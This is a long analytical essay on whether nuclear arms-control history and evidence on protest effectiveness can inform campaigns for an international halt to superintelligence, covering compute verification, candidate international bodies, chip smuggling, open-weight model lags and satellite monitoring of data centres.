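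Timing matters more than it did with uranium. Anyone with access to a finished model can copy it in hours, so discovering a forbidden training run a month late is of very little use to inspectors. The amount of computing used in training is also an imperfect guide to danger, because training methods improve and developers can get more out of a trained model by letting it reason for longer, without a new training run that they would have to declare.

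How hard an agreement is to verify depends a good deal on what it forbids. Inspectors enforcing a limit on what developers may train need to know what the chips are computing, but if large clusters must be switched off, inspectors mostly need to know whether the clusters are using electricity. A stricter rule could therefore be easier to check, which is the same reason the Acheson-Lilienthal Report preferred to take enrichment away from countries altogether. It would also be far more disruptive, because the same clusters run the AI that people already use.

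### Inspectors, assessors, laboratories and standards

Proposals for an international AI body usually borrow from an existing one. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested an IAEA for superintelligence in 2023, and Germany's digital minister did the same three years later. Hatz finds that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk. But the bodies cited do quite different jobs.

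| Model | Its job | The AI version | What it couldn't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspects | Checks chips and data centres | Punish a violator |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assesses research | Reports on abilities and risks | Require anyone to act |
| CERN | Runs a shared laboratory | Builds advanced AI jointly | Stop rival projects |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets standards | Sets safety rules for national regulators | Enforce them alone |

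The IPCC is the easiest institution to copy because it threatens nobody. Governments set it up in 1988 to summarise climate research, and its first report, in 1990, helped prepare the climate convention of 1992. Global emissions have risen by more than half since then. An agreed account of the facts makes negotiation easier, but governments must still be willing to negotiate.

CERN succeeded because no European country could afford its accelerators alone and nobody expected to profit from the research. By contrast, several companies can afford to develop frontier AI, and all of them hope to sell it. A shared AI laboratory would be one more competitor unless governments also closed or absorbed the others. The international atomic authority proposed in 1946 would have acted as a restraint because it would have been a laboratory with a monopoly.

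ICAO has more influence than its formal powers give it. It audits national regulators rather than airlines, and governments can opt out of a standard by notifying it. But other countries can refuse to let in aircraft from places that fall short, and few governments want their airlines barred from flying abroad. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries similarly keep out products from places that fail an international check. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals Hatz reviews, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict chip supplies to countries that stayed outside. This depends on members controlling something other countries need, and those outside are likely to resent it, as many have resented the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

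For a campaign that wants to prevent superintelligence, only inspection deals directly with the problem, so the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues relies on monitoring chips. The other institutional models might prepare for inspection by establishing what the danger is or by giving countries a reason to take part.

### What exists in late 2026

The UN has so far chosen to assess AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the panel's members in February by 117 votes to 2. China and Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States, which has the strongest AI companies, opposed the panel even though it has no binding powers.

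The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presents the panel's first findings. It appeared on 1 July, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). UN News (2026) explains that the report calls for stronger independent evaluation and common standards at a time when AI companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own products. UN News describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

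The UN also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's work. UN News (2026) reported in April that the UN had scheduled the first meeting for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. Both the panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military AI.

Outside the UN, governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and a separate series on military AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that these meetings have drawn attention to the risks but are too broad to deal with nuclear and biological dangers. The older arms control forums haven't filled the gap. Negotiators removed every reference to AI from the draft at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference before it failed in May. In April, Shaw and his colleagues helped bring more than a hundred experts, officials and AI company staff to Asilomar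 in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers later published seven non-binding principles, including that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

The European Union's AI Act has legal force, but only over companies that do business in Europe. No global body can enter a data centre, test a model before release, order a training run to stop or require a developer to declare its chips. The Security Council could in theory demand any of these, but the United States and China, where the leading developers are, can each veto its decisions.

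AI has no international inspectors yet. Governments could start with much less than the full system Baker describes, such as a shared register of large data centres and a few agreed visits. The IAEA made its first inspection at a small research reactor in Norway in 1962, five years after it opened.

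## What a handful of cases can show

The test ban, the freeze, GM crops, Kazakhstan and Leipzig are only five cases, and people who cite them chose most of them because they turned out well. Even if the account of each case is right, five cases are not enough to show that public action generally works, or that it would work on AI.

### The protests that nobody lists

Opponents of nuclear power mention the German protests at Wyhl, where they occupied the site, more often than those at Brokdorf. Up to 100,000 people demonstrated against the Brokdorf reactor in February 1981, but it started up in 1986 and ran for 35 years. In the United States, police arrested more than 1,400 people in 1977 at the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, which has produced electricity since 1990.

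Charlie Harrison looked for cases where people had restrained a technology and protest might have played a part. That is a sensible way to learn what successful campaigns had in common, but it can't show how often protest works, because a list of successes would look the same whether protest worked nine times in ten or once in fifty.

People may also overlook successes. One of Harrison's readers suggested that protests that win quickly end, while those that fail can go on for years and get far more attention. Harrison agreed that long, unsuccessful campaigns may come to mind more easily, and gave the example of Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposed new oil and gas projects. But Just Stop Oil declared victory and ended its protests in 2025, because the government had adopted its demand for no new licences. It is unclear whether the group caused that change, so even sorting campaigns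 into successes and failures can be hard.

Successes can also be hard to see in hindsight because, as Matthijs Maas noted, abandoned technologies come to look unworkable. In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed to dig a harbour in Alaska with nuclear explosions. Inupiat villagers objected, as did some of the biologists studying the site, and the commission shelved the plan in 1962. The harbour was part of a serious programme that went on setting off "peaceful" explosions until 1973, though the idea now sounds too silly to have needed opposition. High costs and a lack of customers did more than protest to end the programme as a whole, but the villagers may still have helped stop the harbour.

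### Harrison's estimates

Any claim about what a protest achieved is partly a claim about what would have happened without it, and nobody can rerun 1982 without the march in New York to find out. The counterfactual effect therefore compares how likely restraint is with protest and without it.

Suppose a government has a 30% chance of restraining a technology if nobody protests and a 45% chance if there is a large movement, so the movement's effect is 15 percentage points. Of a hundred such governments, each facing a large movement, about 45 would choose restraint. About 30 of those would have done so anyway, assuming that protest never causes a government to reject restraint it would otherwise have chosen. So when restraint follows a protest in this example, the odds are two to one that the protest made no difference.

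Harrison at first measured influence as 100 per cent minus the chance of restraint without protest. In the example above, that would give 70 points instead of 15. A reader pointed out the mistake: a thing that happened was not therefore certain to happen, and it might have been no more likely after the protests than before them. Harrison then corrected his definition. His estimates include these:

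| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's stricter climate targets in 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| Reagan's shift towards arms control | 20 to 40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10 to 30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's shift | 5 to 15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
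| Sweden's decision against the bomb | 1 to 15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

Harrison estimated each of these ranges using his own judgement after a few hours' reading, without a formula or a panel of historians. He disclosed that he has taken part in AI protests and says he tried to limit the effect on his conclusions. The ranges show how unsure he felt, but they can't account for facts he never came across.

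The estimates are still useful because they can be checked against each other. If protest affected the treaties only through Reagan, the midpoints (protest raised the chance of his shift by 30 points and of the treaties by 10) imply that his shift raised the chance of the treaties by about 33 points. That seems reasonable, given how much also depended on Gorbachev. But the European protesters could also affect the treaties through the zero option, so 5 to 15 points may be too low for the peace movements as a whole.

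### One cause, two effects

The Fukushima disaster prompted marches in Germany and also gave Angela Merkel a reason to close reactors. Anyone who saw only the marches and the closures would give the marches too much credit. A journal review of Marco Giugni's book *Social Protest and Policy Change* makes the general point that whatever provokes a movement also tends to change public opinion and put pressure on governments. The review gives the example of the Vietnam War, where it is virtually impossible to clearly link the number of protests in the news to war spending or casualties.

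Comparisons between places have the same problem. In an interview with the American Economic Association, the economist Daniel Hungerman imagines that in 1970 Boulder, Colorado, held a big Earth Day celebration and Gary, Indiana, held a smaller one. Boulder is a university town and Gary was built around a steelworks. If people in Boulder cared more about the environment twenty years later, that might have nothing to do with the celebration.

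Campaigners also choose their methods according to their chances of success. A comment on *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule* illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which causes' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those with a chance below 0.1 turn to violence, which triples their chances. Peaceful campaigns then succeed 55 per cent of the time on average and violent ones only 15 per cent, even though violence helped every group that used it. The example shows that a simple comparison of success rates can make the more effective method look less effective, though it isn't evidence that violence works.

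### Counting protests and budgets

Giugni, a political scientist in Geneva, tried to separate these influences statistically. Giugni (2004), in *Social protest and policy change*, compared ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland between 1975 and 1995. He tested three ways in which protest might change policy. It might work by itself, or it might first win over politicians or the public, who then change the policy. It might also work only when it coincides with powerful allies and favourable public opinion. Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, summarise how much support he found for each:

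| How protest might work | Ecology | Antinuclear | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| By itself | Intermediate | Intermediate | Weak |
| By first winning over politicians or the public | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Together with allies and favourable opinion | Strong | Intermediate | Weak |

*Useless Protest?* (Giugni 2007), which analysed the American data alone, was gloomier. It found that none of the three movements had a clear effect by itself. Ecology protests were associated with higher environmental spending when politicians also spoke up for the cause, and antinuclear protests were associated with lower nuclear output when public opinion was also turning against nuclear power. More peace protests were followed by more pro-peace statements from politicians, but not by lower defence spending. Giugni expected the peace movement to do worst, because foreign policy depends partly on other countries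 and states consider defence close to their core interests. A demand for an international halt to superintelligence would face both obstacles.

The peace movement's poor result depends a good deal on how policy is measured. Giugni used the defence budget, which wouldn't show the freeze campaign's best-supported achievement, bringing arms talks forward. Jeffrey Knopf looked at American decisions to seek talks and found an effect. Giugni also had only about twenty yearly figures for each movement, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

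Giugni and Yamasaki reanalysed the three-country data using a different method. They classified 30 periods by whether protest was high or low, whether public opinion was favourable and whether the movement had strong allies in parliament. They concluded that high protest alone was never enough to change policy, but some of their own results are hard to reconcile with this. In Switzerland in 1985–86 and the United States in 1987–90, environmental policy changed after high protest with neither favourable opinion nor strong allies. When they compared countries instead of movements, they used different cut-offs, and public opinion in the same two periods counted as favourable. Their conclusion is not very secure, because it depends on which cut-offs they use.

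Another weakness is that the analysis allows only five years for protest to affect nuclear policy, so it can't detect slower effects. In 1990 Swiss voters approved a ten-year halt to new nuclear plants. The analysis counts this as a change without protest, because antinuclear protest had been fading since about 1983. But the antinuclear movement had begun its main campaign, against a planned plant at Kaiseraugst, in 1975, and may have helped create the public opinion that won the vote.

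The cases support only fairly modest conclusions. Protest seems to achieve more when someone in power already wants to help, and more for clean air than for disarmament.

### Rain on the day of the march

A better way to deal with shared causes is to find something that changes the size of a protest by chance. Rain keeps people at home, whatever they think about politics. If two towns were equally likely to have rain on a certain day and only one did, the difference in turnout between them is partly luck. Researchers can then see whether the dry towns went on to behave differently:

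$$\text{votes per protester} = \frac{\text{votes in dry towns} - \text{votes in wet towns}}{\text{protesters in dry towns} - \text{protesters in wet towns}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that dry towns averaged 500 protesters and wet towns 400, and that dry towns later cast an average of 300 more votes for the party the protesters favoured. Each extra protester would then have brought in three votes.

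*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied this idea to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, the tax filing deadline. Where the weather was good, the local movement became stronger and more people voted Republican in the 2010 elections, with each extra protester adding well over one Republican vote. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. The paper concludes that the rallies changed people's views and didn't only reveal existing ones. Susanne Lohmann explains the influence of the Leipzig marches by the existing views they revealed.

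The effects of activism may last for decades. *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) uses the weather on 22 April 1970, the first Earth Day, to study the event's long-term effects. Places with unusually bad weather that day had weaker support for the environment 10 to 20 years later, especially among people who were of school age at the time. They also had more carbon monoxide in the air, and babies born there in the following decades had a higher risk of congenital abnormalities. If that is right, studies that only measure results after a year or two will miss much of what activism does.

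This is the strongest evidence that protest can have an effect of its own, but it covers only the effect of larger events compared with smaller ones, in counties where the movement existed anyway. The researchers also needed many places with separate results. Weather data can't show what the marches contributed to the 1987 missile treaty, because the treaty was a single result. The Tea Party also had a major party ready to take up its demands, which makes it a good example of protest combined with powerful allies.

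### The 3.5 per cent rule

Activists often quote a much simpler finding. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign in which at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part had succeeded, and presented this in a 2013 talk. According to the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, the figure refers to the number of people at a single peak event, not everyone who joined in. In the United States today, 3.5 per cent would be about 12 million people. The 1982 New York rally, usually estimated at a million people, drew less than half of one per cent of Americans.

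Chenoweth (2024) has since qualified the rule in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calling it a description of past campaigns and a tendency, not a law. In Bahrain, a movement that began in 2011 failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 per cent, so falling short of it isn't a sign that a movement will fail.

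The data behind the rule has gaps as well. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) argues that peaceful campaigns that fail early often leave no trace in the record, whereas failed armed revolts usually do. It found that adding one missing nonviolent failure would, on average, overturn the main statistical finding that peaceful campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. This is probably less of a problem for the 3.5 per cent rule, since historians would be unlikely to overlook a crowd that large. Nonviolent campaigns may also be succeeding less often. *Only a moment in time* (Dahl et al., 2026) cites Chenoweth's figures that they succeeded more than 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s and 34 per cent after 2010, but cautions that the evidence for a decline is mostly descriptive.

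Large crowds can also be a result of a movement's success. In Leipzig the biggest marches came after the police had let the crowd of 9 October pass. Protest is safer when a government is losing control, so very large crowds will tend to appear where the government was about to fall anyway.

A rule about revolutions, even a perfectly reliable one, might not help people who want to change a law. Matthews (2020) points out in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* that the campaigns in the data aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. None of the nonviolent ones took place in the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand. Asked in 2016 about other aims, including antinuclear ones, Chenoweth answered, "we don't know yet". Matthews belongs to Extinction Rebellion, the climate movement that did most to spread the rule, and wrote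 the article because he thought the rule was leading the movement to neglect other tactics.

Public protest is probably less effective at changing an elected government's policy than at bringing down a dictator. A dictator falls when soldiers and officials stop obeying, and a huge crowd can persuade them to stop. An elected government can relieve the pressure by adopting part of the demand, giving the movement's leaders a role or sending the question to a committee. Reagan's officials handled the freeze campaign partly by borrowing its language. Restraint on a technology also has to last, whereas removing a ruler is a single event.

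New Zealand gives some idea of what reaching the threshold can mean in a democracy. The government introduced a bill to cut emissions in May 2019. On 27 September an estimated 170,000 people, 3.5 per cent of the population, joined a climate strike, and Greenpeace's New Zealand branch said this was "enough to change our world". Six weeks later parliament passed the bill by 119 votes to 1. The strike may have made it harder for the opposition to vote against the bill, but it wasn't the reason the government introduced it.

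Aiming for 3.5 per cent might even be a mistake. Rupert Read, then a spokesman for Extinction Rebellion, argued that the campaigns that passed that figure drew their crowds by trying to speak to most of their country, and had never aimed for a number.

### What an analogy is for

The nuclear comparison may be worth making even if we can't use it to predict how AI protests will turn out. Hatz reviewed 43 works and found in them three uses for the comparison that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons.

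A handful of historical cases can supply concepts for thinking about AI. For example, some writers have adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back from seizing a decisive lead because each could sabotage the other's AI systems. Cases can also show what fails. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb project despite its extreme secrecy, and concluded that an AI developer shouldn't leave safety research until the last moment and count on a secret lead to provide the time. Finally, cases can widen the range of options people consider. American officials once proposed handing the atomic bomb to an international body, which makes equally drastic plans for AI harder to dismiss as unthinkable.

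Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so her sample was likely to make the comparison between the two look useful. A scholar who decided that the comparison was worthless would have had little reason to write such a work. The works also have little to do with protest. She sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

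Only the widening of options supports the claim that the public can change AI's course, and only a weak version of that claim. It is a good answer to anyone who says governments would never consider giving up such a powerful technology, but it doesn't show that they would go through with it or that protesters would be the reason. Concepts such as deterrence and verification help both sides equally, since critics can use them to argue that restraint will fail. Warnings are useful to campaigners choosing a strategy, but some, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, make success look less likely. To claim that public pressure would probably work on AI, campaigners would have to show that whatever made protest effective in the earlier cases is also present for AI, such as allies in office or a company vulnerable to public hostility.

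## How AI differs from nuclear weapons

People who want a worldwide halt to AI development often treat nuclear weapons as the technology most like AI that governments have restrained. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI, describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as "one of the clearest historical analogues" for governing advanced AI. Critics reply that AI and nuclear weapons differ in ways that weaken the comparison.

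Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, describe three differences in their AI Frontiers essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). AI is useful across the whole economy, it needs nothing that governments can withhold as easily as enriched uranium, and its strategic value grows by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't. Other critics of the nuclear comparison add several more differences, though a few of these make AI easier to restrain.

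### A technology with many uses

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and Horowitz and Kahn think weapons are clearly the most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom. AI has uses in almost every kind of work, and even armies mostly want it for tasks such as planning and logistics. When atmospheric nuclear tests stopped in 1963, hardly anyone lost money or was inconvenienced. A strict limit on AI would affect millions of voters who have nothing to do with dangerous research.

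This objection is much weaker against a ban on superintelligence than against a ban on all AI. Chemistry is as useful as AI, yet governments have outlawed chemical weapons. Factories make millions of tonnes of chlorine for plastics and clean water, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans it only as a weapon.

But the comparison with chlorine is weaker for training. Companies improve their ordinary products by training more capable general models, and the same work might lead to superintelligence. A ceiling on capability would therefore deprive users of better products in later years. They might not mind much, since people rarely miss a product they have never used.

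### Value by degrees

Even an old and crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which followed long-standing fears that Iran would get a bomb. An AI model's usefulness depends on how well it performs, so AI has no equivalent of a first nuclear test, which shows everyone that a country has the bomb, and each small improvement may look too harmless to forbid.

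But the nuclear line is partly a human invention. Most power stations use uranium in which less than 5 per cent is the type that splits easily, while bombs typically use about 90 per cent. Governments chose 20 per cent as the start of "highly enriched", although a plant that has reached 5 per cent has done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Governments have also agreed to limit weapons that had no natural threshold, where more was simply better. In 1922 the main naval powers capped the total tonnage of their battleships and mostly kept to the cap until the mid-1930s.

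A limit can work on a continuous scale if inspectors can measure the quantity being limited. They can measure uranium enrichment, but not yet how dangerous an AI model is.

Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception, which is that superintelligence might give whoever built it a lasting advantage, making its value all or nothing. They set this aside because they consider superintelligence "an ambiguous and unproven concept", but it is what most of the campaigners want to prevent. The exception doesn't necessarily help the campaigners, because every competitor has a stronger reason to keep going if the winner gets everything.

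### Chips and uranium

Advanced chips are AI's closest counterpart to enriched uranium. Nvidia, an American company, dominates their design. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them, using circuit-printing machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn accepted that this supply chain is concentrated but expected smuggling, Chinese competition and more efficient software to make the concentration matter less.

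Eighteen months later, Chinese competition looks like the weakest part of that argument. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei would make about 1.5 million chips, far less powerful than Nvidia's, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside a processor, and American export controls keep the best chip-printing machines out of China. If it had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

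Chinese chipmakers are doing better in their home market. Tom's Hardware, a trade publication, reports that they delivered 1.65 million AI chips and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 per cent. That is partly because the American and Chinese governments have both restricted what Nvidia can sell there.

Smuggling is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. This combines two estimates, one based on chips that disappeared on their way to legitimate buyers and the other on chips that turned up on the Chinese grey market. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling went undetected. Trade records also look suspicious. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded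 $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power, but only 3 per cent of the world's. A 3 per cent leak of the world's separated plutonium would be a catastrophe, because the total is more than 500 tonnes and 3 per cent would be enough for roughly 2,000 bombs. But 3 per cent of the world's AI chips isn't enough to keep up with the leading American companies, which buy more every year, so controls can hold a competitor back even if some chips get through.

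They are much less use for keeping a particular capability out of everyone's hands. Suppose that training a certain dangerous model takes $K$ chips with today's methods, and that better methods divide the requirement by $g$ each year. After $t$ years it takes

$$\frac{K}{g^{t}}$$

chips for the same length of time. With invented numbers, a model that needs 300,000 chips now would need about 11,000 in three years if the requirement fell by two-thirds a year. The smugglers in Epoch's estimate could have supplied that many times over. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI.

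Chip controls also depend on governments wanting them. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, the most powerful AI chip an American government had approved for sale there, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. In November 2026 the same administration tightened its controls. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres outside China, and a new rule requires a licence to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

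Even so, the controls and America's head start have left China with far less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share higher, at about an eighth of the world's total, because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

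### Models that anyone can copy

Trained models are much harder to withhold than chips. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it. Hatz reports that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel. The closest may be the uranium centrifuge designs that the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold to Libya, Iran and North Korea. His customers still had to build the plants and find the uranium, whereas someone who downloads a model has the finished product.

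Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long this spread takes. For each open-weight model, he found when a public closed model had first reached the same score on an index of benchmark tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the lag has averaged four months since January. These lags would be longer if they accounted for any better closed models that companies haven't released.

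Chinese companies are only about three months behind, which is surprising given how few of the chips China has. One explanation is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips as three American resources that kept Chinese developers close to the frontier, and reports that the US government and American laboratories acted against all three in November. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests instead that the shortage of chips pushed Chinese developers to use them more efficiently.

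Moonshot attributes its progress to its own designs. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), points out that the new model improved on the last one even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence for Moonshot's account, but only a few months had passed, and the company could have collected the data it needed earlier.

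The effect of restraint depends heavily on which explanation is right. If the followers depend on distillation, a halt by the leading companies would slow them down too, because they would have no stronger model to learn from. If they depend mostly on their own methods, they would catch up with the leaders within months and could then keep advancing. The 93 days show how quickly another company can match an existing model, not how long it would take to build the next one with nobody ahead to follow.

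Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, would rather use the delay between when an AI capability first appears and when it becomes generally available than try to make that delay permanent. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls it an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare. Three months may be enough to fix a lot of vulnerable software. The delay wouldn't help against a system that its own developer can't control, because such a system is dangerous from the first copy.

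### Private companies and their investors

In 1946 the US Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all the country's fissionable material. Private firms ran some of the plants as contractors, but they had no market for bombs to protect. AI is mostly privately owned. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Restraint would take expected profits from some of the world's richest companies and from everyone whose pension fund holds their shares.

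It would also cost some countries more than others. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

Private ownership may not make restraint harder overall. A government that owns a weapon has to restrain itself, and military secrecy keeps the public out of the decision. The public couldn't boycott the Atomic Energy Commission, but companies have customers who can leave, staff who can go to a competitor and shareholders who dislike lawsuits. The campaign against GM food succeeded largely by making supermarkets afraid to sell it. Some AI companies could also tolerate a limit on training. Amazon and Microsoft would still rent out computers if nobody were allowed to train a larger model, although OpenAI and Anthropic would have much more to lose.

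Because AI is privately owned, campaigners still face opponents with a lot of money for lobbying. Private ownership also gives many ordinary voters a financial reason to oppose restraint, which they never had with nuclear weapons.

### Speed, and the missing Hiroshima

AI's progress is fast and hard to predict, and according to several works in Hatz's review, institutions can't keep up with it. Nuclear technology also moved fast at first, with the first bomb exploding six and a half years after physicists discovered fission in December 1938. But an atmospheric nuclear explosion was still the same thing ten years after the test ban, whereas a rule based on the computing power used to train an AI model can be out of date in a year or two.

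Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, discusses a related problem called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they can see its problems, changing it is difficult. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) applies this to the internet, whose designers hardly thought about national security. People have been warning about the dangers of AI from the beginning, so the problem of foresight is less severe, but acting in time could be harder because AI may be easy to change for only a very short period.

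The speed of AI development also matters for public movements, which can campaign for years before policy changes. Seven years passed between Randall Forsberg's call for a nuclear freeze and the missile treaty, and Germans campaigned against nuclear power for four decades before their last reactor closed.

Vermeer thinks the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, together with later weapons tests and accidents such as Chernobyl, gave people a fear of nuclear technology that AI might never inspire. Experts could also describe nuclear war in detail, including how many warheads each side would fire and what the smoke would do to the climate. He finds accounts of an AI catastrophe much vaguer.

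Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked and what it did to a city, but it didn't settle whether the bomb was a mistake or how much harm it could do. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of its use. Officials were still denying the harm from fallout in the 1950s, and scientists didn't describe nuclear winter until the early 1980s. People have also acted before a danger was proven, as when shoppers gave up CFC sprays while the damage to the ozone layer was only a hypothesis.

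After August 1945 nobody could call atomic bombs science fiction, but some well-informed people do call superintelligence that. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months, and Vermeer notes that even many of its signatories ignored it. He thinks a pause might do better after an incident that made the danger obvious. An accident with a weaker system might make it obvious, or people might see the accident as an ordinary product failure. An event that proved nobody can control a superintelligence would probably come too late to be useful.

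### Differences that favour restraint

No government has a superintelligence to give up, no army has planned around one, and no town depends on a factory that makes one. Most countries that decided against nuclear weapons also did so before starting a programme to build them.

Nuclear history also includes an attempt to forgo a weapon that didn't exist yet. In October 1949, weeks after Americans learned of the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to develop the hydrogen bomb, which nobody knew how to build. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join the US in promising not to develop it. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to continue, largely because he feared the Soviet Union would build the bomb first. Both countries had tested hydrogen bombs by the end of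 1955.

So the fact that a weapon doesn't exist yet isn't enough to stop its development. But scientists and officials argued about the hydrogen bomb almost entirely in secret, which gave the public little chance to take part. Today AI developers talk openly about superintelligence.

Frontier training also happens in buildings that are very hard to hide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures to study a large Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. Coloured ghosting in one picture showed that the fans were turning. From this and estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they concluded that the site had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, or 7 per cent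 of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Iraq hid much of its enrichment work from inspectors in the 1980s, but it would have had far more trouble hiding a data center the size of Colossus 2. Estimates of chip numbers from overhead images are rough, however, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. The images also can't show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a determined developer might spread the training over several smaller sites.

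The last difference is that a superintelligence could harm whoever builds it. A country that builds a bomb has to worry about accidents and about being attacked, but the bomb doesn't act on its own. Let $p$ be the builder's estimate of the chance of losing control, $V$ what the builder gains if all goes well and $L$ what it loses if control fails. Compared with not building at all, going ahead makes sense only if

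$$(1-p)V > pL, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{V}{V+L}$$

If losing control would be nine times as bad as success would be good, a builder should stop once it thinks the risk is above 10 per cent. It would do so out of self-interest, without a treaty or an inspector.

Each builder relies on its own estimate of the risk, and the one that goes ahead will tend to be the most optimistic. If nine companies put the risk at 20 per cent and the tenth puts it at 2 per cent, the caution of the nine doesn't protect anyone if the tenth goes ahead. Most of the loss would also fall on people outside the company, so even a builder with an accurate estimate might accept more risk than the public would. Campaigners can still influence builders' decisions by persuading executives and officials that the danger is real, whereas the Soviet Union couldn't have been persuaded to give up its bombs by evidence that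 they were dangerous.

### RAND's four comparisons

Vermeer compares AI with four technologies that governments and scientists have tried to control since the Second World War.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious security or safety risks** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Military and civilian uses** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Hard for newcomers to develop** | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
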